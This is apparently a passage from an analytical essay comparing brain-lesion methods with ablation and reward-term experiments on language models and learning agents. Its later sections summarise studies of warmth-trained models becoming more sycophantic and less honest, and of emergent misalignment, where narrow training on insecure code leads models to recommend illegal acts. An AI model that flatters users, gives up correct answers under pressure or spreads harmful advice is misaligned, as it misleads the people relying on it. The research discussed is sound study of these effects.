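| 15% of units, at random | 51 | 53 |

Damaging the chosen units does far more harm than damaging the same number of random units, but a larger random lesion has almost the same effect on both scores. The chosen units are therefore important to the model in general. To show that they specialise in meaning, a researcher would have to compare lesions that cause the same overall loss and find that damaging the chosen units lowers the meaning score much more than the grammar score.

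A small lesion can disable a whole language model. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, set 1 per cent of the weights in six multilingual models to zero, choosing weights that were important in every language. They then tested how well the models' activations predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to a story. The accuracy of the predictions fell by 60 per cent, and random lesions did less harm. But in one model the same lesion raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, which is far worse than guessing at random. A model that badly damaged would show a deficit on almost any test. Their lesions of weights important for only one language are more informative, because the models kept working and the predictions got worse mainly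 for speakers of that language.

Researchers also need to vary the amount of damage, because otherwise they cannot tell a part that does nothing from one whose loss shows only after further damage. When Roll and colleagues moved from models with a billion weights to one with seven billion, removing a component from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the difference between attention and feed-forward damage reappeared only when they damaged several layers at once. In the smaller models, the difference remained when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms. They concede that they could not match the lesions for general harm in every model and layer.

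### Self-repair

Damaged language models also compensate, without any learning. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer from a model, a later layer often changed its output and made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a common technique that switches units off at random and would encourage spare capacity.

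To measure self-repair, researchers compare how much a head contributes directly to the right answer with how far the answer's score falls when they remove it:

change in score = −(direct contribution) + self-repair

If a head contributes 3 points and removing it lowers the score by only 2, self-repair is 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this measurement for every attention head in a model with a billion weights, across a million pieces of text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete.

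Self-repair can hide a part's role from researchers who remove one part at a time. The language model GPT-2 Small can complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of its 144 attention heads do most of the name-copying, and eight others act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing heads one at a time barely distinguished the backups from heads that do nothing for this task. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the three main heads first, this rose to 94 per cent.

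A smaller loss than expected does not always mean that another part has stepped in, though. *Copy Suppression* and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* point to a different cause. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in this circuit to two heads that normally push against the name. When the copying heads are gone, these two have less to push against. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) generalises the point and argues that much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights already at work in the intact model. The two explanations can produce identical lesion results, as this invented example shows:

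| Design | Intact | Main head removed | Other head removed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, which adds 1 only when the main head is silent | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 |
| Counterweight, which subtracts a third of what the main head adds | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 |

In both designs, the main head contributes 3 points and removing it lowers the score by 2, so the formula (contribution minus drop in score) gives a self-repair of 1. In the first design, a backup head adds 1 point once the main head is gone. In the second, a counterweight head subtracts 1 point while the main head is present and stops when it is removed, so no head has taken over. Removing only the other head distinguishes the designs, because the score stays at 3 with the backup but rises from 2 to 3 with the counterweight.

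Neuropsychologists face the same ambiguity and can seldom run that second test. When the twin A.M. recognised fearful faces without a working amygdala, another region may have taken over its function, or a region that normally opposes the amygdala may have become less active. The amount of self-repair also depends on training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair in one head grew steadily as the model trained more on the naming task, until it changed abruptly. Two models with the same design but different training could therefore respond differently to the same lesion.

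Unlike self-repair, retraining violates the subtraction assumption. In their first study of OLMoE, Wang and colleagues froze the damaged experts and trained the healthy ones on everyday conversations, as a rough counterpart of speech therapy. Grammar accuracy recovered from 57 to 65 per cent, and the correlation on the meaning test rose from 0.09 to 0.21. Training on examples from the tests themselves raised the scores to 99 per cent and 0.62, higher than before the damage. A tester who saw only those scores would conclude that nothing was wrong, although the damaged experts had not recovered.

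### Human divisions in an artificial system

The last of the four steps from patient to machine assumes that a division found in people will also suit an artificial system. Damaged language models showed individual symptoms without the human syndromes, and the heads behind Broca-like and Wernicke-like answers largely overlapped. This happened even though language should be a favourable case for the assumption, since the models learn from human writing and do something that people do. An engineer who relied on the clinical categories would look for a grammar part and a meaning part in such a model, and would miss the differences between early and late layers that Roll and colleagues found by damaging the model.

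Broca and Wernicke lesions had more distinct effects in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, than in OLMo, which has no experts. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that how separable two abilities are depends partly on the model's design, and studies of patients cannot show that dependence.

All of these lesion studies test language, not social motives. Concern and caution might be more or less separate in a machine than grammar and meaning are. Damaging a trained network could show whether the two motives rely on the same heads, but not which rewards produced the motives, which is the question that matters most to a designer of rewards. Developers normally use a reward function to train a network and leave it out of the finished model, so there is no reward term to switch off. To learn which rewards produced concern and caution, researchers have to change the rewards and train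 the system again.

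## Training artificial agents with social rewards added, changed or left out

To find out what a "concern" term does, a designer has to change the rewards the agent learns from, since a finished agent no longer receives rewards. If she deletes the term before training starts, the agent has one less incentive to show concern for others, and it learns everything else without that incentive.

An agent trained without a social reward term resembles a person with a developmental condition. An injury corresponds to training an agent with the term and then removing either the units that hold what it learned or, if training continues, the term itself. Such an agent may keep helping people out of habit long after helping stops being rewarded. Early and late losses can therefore look quite different, as they did in Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's past-tense network. The closest experiments for early conditions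 such as Williams syndrome change the reward before training.

### Guilt and envy in two games

Economists use the name inequity aversion for a dislike of unequal outcomes. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt built a model of it that fits many laboratory games, including one in which most people who receive some money hand a stranger between 10 and 50 per cent of it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned the model into a reward function for agents at DeepMind, an AI company. Agent *i* receives

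reward = *r*(*i*) − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*e*(*j*) − *e*(*i*), 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*e*(*i*) − *e*(*j*), 0)

Here *r* is what the agent has just earned, *N* is the number of agents, and *e* is an agent's recent earnings, a running total that decays over time. The first sum covers agents with higher recent earnings than agent *i*, and the second covers those with lower. Hughes and colleagues compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt.

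The best results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Suppose five agents have recent earnings of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0. The agent with 3 is ahead of the others by 7 in all, so guilt reduces its reward by 0.05/4 × 7, or about 0.09. Envy reduces the reward of the agent with 0 by 5/4 × 8 = 10, because it is behind the others by 8 in all. Apples are the only thing the agents can earn, and each is worth 1.

Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, so some agent has to stop collecting apples and clear the waste. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch never recovers once the agents have picked all its apples. In both games an agent can also fine another, in which case the agent issuing the fine loses 1 point and the agent fined loses 50.

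| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No social term | Fail to cooperate | Fail to cooperate |
| Guilt only | Two of the five clean regularly, and the group does well | Small improvement |
| Envy only | No improvement | Large improvement, even if only one agent is envious |

Guilt works in Cleanup because clearing waste creates apples for others, which quickly reduces the guilt. In Harvest, guilt is a noisy signal that depends on where the apples are. Envy works in Harvest because envious agents fine those who take too many apples as they take them. Fining helps little in Cleanup because it does not make cleaning more attractive.

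Someone who saw only the behaviour of the guilty and envious groups would find a double dissociation and correctly infer two components. But she would probably name them public spirit and self-restraint, and the reward function contains neither. The restraint in Harvest came largely from fines, which wasted much of what the group earned. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, although they gained no apples by it. This envy is close to the spite that Byrnes would leave out of a machine, yet it produced most of the benefit in Harvest.

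A reward term can also have the right weight and still provide no benefit. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and the group cooperated only when most of its members had the guilt term. A researcher who examined one guilty agent among four selfish ones might well conclude that guilt has no effect on cooperation.

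The experiment sidesteps Byrnes's grounding problem, because each agent could read every other agent's recent earnings as a number.

### Psychiatric conditions as four numbers

Hughes and colleagues started with a theory of ordinary people. Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2019), in *A Story of Two Streams*, started with patients and translated their conditions into settings for a learning agent. The agent keeps separate estimates of the gains and the losses that follow each action. After each action, it updates both estimates by the same rule:

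new estimate = λ × old estimate + learning rate × (*w* × what just happened + expected future value − old estimate)

The setting *w* fixes how strongly a new gain or loss counts, and λ fixes how much of the old estimate survives. With two settings for gains and two for losses, a condition becomes four numbers. The agents' actual settings varied slightly around these values:

| Condition | λ, gains | *w*, gains | λ, losses | *w*, losses |
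|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate forgetting, for comparison | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Addiction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ADHD | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chronic pain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Frontotemporal dementia (behavioural variant) | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 |

None of these settings concerns other people. Lin and colleagues note that frontotemporal dementia often destroys empathy, but the weight of 100 on gains represents the patients' overeating. ADHD and Alzheimer's disease, which have little in common clinically, differ by 0.1 on two settings, and the random variation around each value is just as large.

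Lin and colleagues chose the values by hand. They ran the agents on a simple choice game, on Pac-Man and on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw from four decks of cards, two of which lose money in the long run. For the card game, they compared the agents with records of healthy players, not patients. They do not claim that the agents capture the disorders, and they say realistic values would have to come from patients' data.

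Some of the resemblances that Lin and colleagues report follow almost automatically from how they set up the agents. In Pac-Man, the chronic pain agent hid in a corner and ignored the food beside it, which they liken to patients' behaviour. But they had halved this agent's response to gains and given it a perfect memory for losses, so it could hardly have done otherwise. The card game was a fairer test because the outcome was not obvious from the settings, and there the agent did not match patients. In the research they review, people with chronic pain draw from the bad decks more often than healthy people do, but the chronic pain agent won more than any other agent in one version of the game and came second in the other. Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe its success as consistent with the clinical picture.

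### Training a language model to be warm

Developers often shape a language model's personality by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The model learns to imitate the examples, so this training doesn't need a reward term that could be added or removed. Fine-tuning experiments can still show whether one social trait changes while the others stay the same.

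In the best-known case, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained language models to be warmer, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025). They took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions with checkable answers.

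The original models were wrong on 4 to 35 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and the topic. Warm training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The largest rise was 8.6 points, on medical questions. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

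Warm training barely changed the models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one of them. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style as well, and these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models.

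The warm replies contained more validating language, so the models may have learned to validate people's beliefs along with their feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the two go together in the human writing models learn from, because people soften the truth to be kind. They also suggest that human raters, whose judgements help train these models, may prefer a warm answer to a correct one.

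In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the warmth study lacked the most important control, a model trained on the same kind of conversations without rewriting. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three models on it. Training on unrewritten conversations did about as much harm as training on warm ones. In both cases, the score of one model, Llama, fell from 74 to 65 per cent on a test of common falsehoods. They conclude that the main cause is training on material unlike the tests, and that warmth is secondary.

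They then trained the models on 4,803 examples that did resemble the tests, either with warm replies throughout or with a tone suited to each task, such as a direct one for mathematics and a warm one for emotional support. Most scores now held steady even with warm replies. The exception was a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere:

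| Model | Original | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth reduced honesty in all three models and left it lower than the suited tone did. The test had only 125 questions, so the difference between the two tones could be chance for DeepSeek, but that is unlikely for Qwen. Shi and colleagues have shown that fine-tuning can damage a model without any warmth, but their figures also suggest that warmth does some further damage to honesty.

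Another experiment, closer to a social reward term, used reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy alongside others for the length and quality of the reply. The empathy reward made the models more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about what they believed.

The link between agreeableness and sycophancy varies from model to model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 openly available models. It reports that the agreeable persona made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B much more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect in some other models.

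### Kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy itself consists of several behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways a model can respond to a user's claim: agreeing although it knows the claim is wrong, agreeing because the claim is right, and praising the user lavishly. For each behaviour, they computed a direction from the model's activations with and without that behaviour, added or subtracted the direction while the model answered, and counted how often each of the three behaviours occurred.

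In a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, pushing along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the larger change in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Pushing along the direction for praise changed praise by 9.3 points, and the larger change in the other two behaviours averaged 0.4. The separation was less complete in a smaller Llama model, where pushing along the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

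An observer who sees only the model's answers cannot distinguish true from false agreement, because the model repeats what the user said in both cases. In the early layers of the Qwen model, the directions for the two were almost the same, with a similarity of about 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. By layer 25, the similarity was about 0.07.

The separation was clearest on short prompts about arithmetic and simple facts, and weaker but still present on harder questions and in longer conversations. A more important limit for a designer is that Vennemeyer and colleagues adjusted models that had already been trained. They showed that someone who knows the right direction can change one kind of sycophancy alone. Ordinary training does not target a single direction, and the warm models became more sycophantic although nobody intended it.

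Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, explicitly borrowed the idea of double dissociation from neuropsychology. They compared giving in on matters of fact with giving in on matters of opinion. For each kind they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether it has given in. If both kinds share a representation, a probe trained on one should work on the other. A score of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 means guessing.

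| Probe | Tested on its own kind | Tested on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama, facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two kinds of sycophancy are largely separate in Llama and largely shared in Gemma. Baez and colleagues also reduced Llama's sycophancy more by adjusting the two directions separately than by using one combined direction. They tested only two models, and they acknowledge that unintended differences between their examples may have affected the probes. Still, Llama and Gemma do much the same job and are both sycophantic, yet a dissociation found in one would mislead an engineer working on the other. Caramazza had to assume universality for human minds, but it fails between these two language models.

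*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the part of the pressure towards sycophancy that arises in training to the rubric, the written instructions a judge uses to score a model's answers. If that is right, a single badly worded line could encourage several kinds of sycophancy at once, even if they are distinct inside the model.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

The effects of training can spread much further than from warmth to flattery. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on narrow material, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training on insecure computer code or bad advice can cause much broader misbehaviour, such as recommending illegal acts or expressing disturbing views. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

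Training a model on bad code can also make it behave badly in other areas, which a designer who thought in terms of separate parts would not expect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that this affects some questions much more than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's activations before the narrow training, so the outcome depends on what the model had already learned as well as on the new training. Varying the learning schedule did not produce a model that mastered the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

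A small set of examples on one topic caused the model's general failure of conscience, but a clinician who didn't know its history would look for a general cause. The usual difficulty with patients is the reverse, because researchers who see a narrow loss are tempted to infer a part with an equally narrow function.

### Separate terms, connected behaviour

Two motives can be separate in the code, so that a programmer can delete the line for one and leave the other. They can be separate in the trained network, so that an experimenter can adjust one without changing the other. They can also be separate in their effects, so that training an agent with more of one does not change the behavior related to the other. Evidence about one kind of separation does not show whether the other kinds are present.

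The simplest reason is that an agent has limited time and effort. Imagine an assistant that spends a share *a* of its effort on comforting the user and the rest on checking facts. Its designers write one term for comfort and another for accuracy:

reward = *w* × √*a* + √(1 − *a*)

Because of the square roots, the first bit of effort on either task helps most. The reward is highest when *a* = *w*²/(1 + *w*²), so an assistant that learns perfectly will reach that value.

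| Weight on comfort, *w* | Share of effort on comfort | Comfort | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The accuracy term is unchanged, but accuracy halves between the first row and the last. The first assistant is accurate and cold, and the last is comforting and unreliable. They form a double dissociation although they have the same two terms and differ in only one weight. An engineer who concluded that the last assistant lacked an accuracy term would add one it already had.

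Limited effort probably does not explain the warm language models' behaviour, since saying something kind takes few words and their replies were shorter than the original models'. They more likely learned a way of talking in which kindness and agreement come together. Either way, a designer who adds a social reward has to measure behaviour that the reward does not cover.

### A direct test of a clinical mapping

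Experiments of this kind could test a claim such as "psychopathy is what happens when the concern term is missing". Researchers would train groups of agents in a shared world where they can help, harm, deceive and punish one another. Every agent would start from the same design and have the same non-social rewards. Only its concern term would differ:

| Version | Concern term during training |
|---|---|
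| Ordinary | Present at full weight |
| Missing | Weight of zero from the start |
| Weak | One fifth of full weight |
| Reversed | Full weight with a minus sign, so that others' distress is rewarding |
| Not consulted | Full weight, but active only when something prompts the agent to consider the other |
| Lost late | Full weight for the first half of training, then zero |

Each altered agent should be trained among ordinary ones, just as psychopathic people grow up among ordinary people, because Hughes and colleagues found that the effect of guilt depends on who else has it. The researchers would also need to train many agents of each version from different random starting points. About 17 agents per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation between two versions, and about 64 would be needed for half that difference. A laboratory can train that many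 agents, whereas few clinics could recruit that many patients with the same condition.

The researchers would then give the agents tests modelled on the clinical ones, writing down the pattern they expect before seeing any scores. On the missing-term account of psychopathy, an agent without concern should predict other agents' feelings about as well as an ordinary agent does, but give up no reward to spare them a loss. It could easily turn out worse at predicting feelings, because an agent with no stake in others' feelings may attend to them less and so understand them less, as Byrnes's account of practice implies.

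Tests are most informative when the agents' settings don't dictate the results. Lin and colleagues' Pac-Man result was weak evidence because the settings had almost dictated it. In Blair's work, psychopathic players kept pressing buttons that lost them their own points. If agents without a concern term developed the same weakness, even with intact penalties for their own losses, that would be surprising evidence for the mapping. If they learned to avoid losses normally, the missing term would explain callousness but not Berg's other deficit, which would need at least one more cause.

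The experiment also needs agents trained without some non-social reward, such as one for exploring, whose overall performance drops by a similar amount. Otherwise the researchers could not tell a pattern specific to concern from the general effects of poorer training.

A match would show that a missing term is enough to produce the pattern in agents of this kind, but not that psychopathy arises that way in people. Other versions might also match just as well. To check, the researchers could give the scores to a neuropsychologist who does not know which agent is which and ask her to sort the agents into the five altered versions. Guessing would place about one agent in five correctly. If she did no better, the tests could not identify the fault even among agents whose reward functions are fully known. If she could tell a missing term from a weak one, and both from one that is not consulted,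 the tests that let her do so would be the ones to give to patients.
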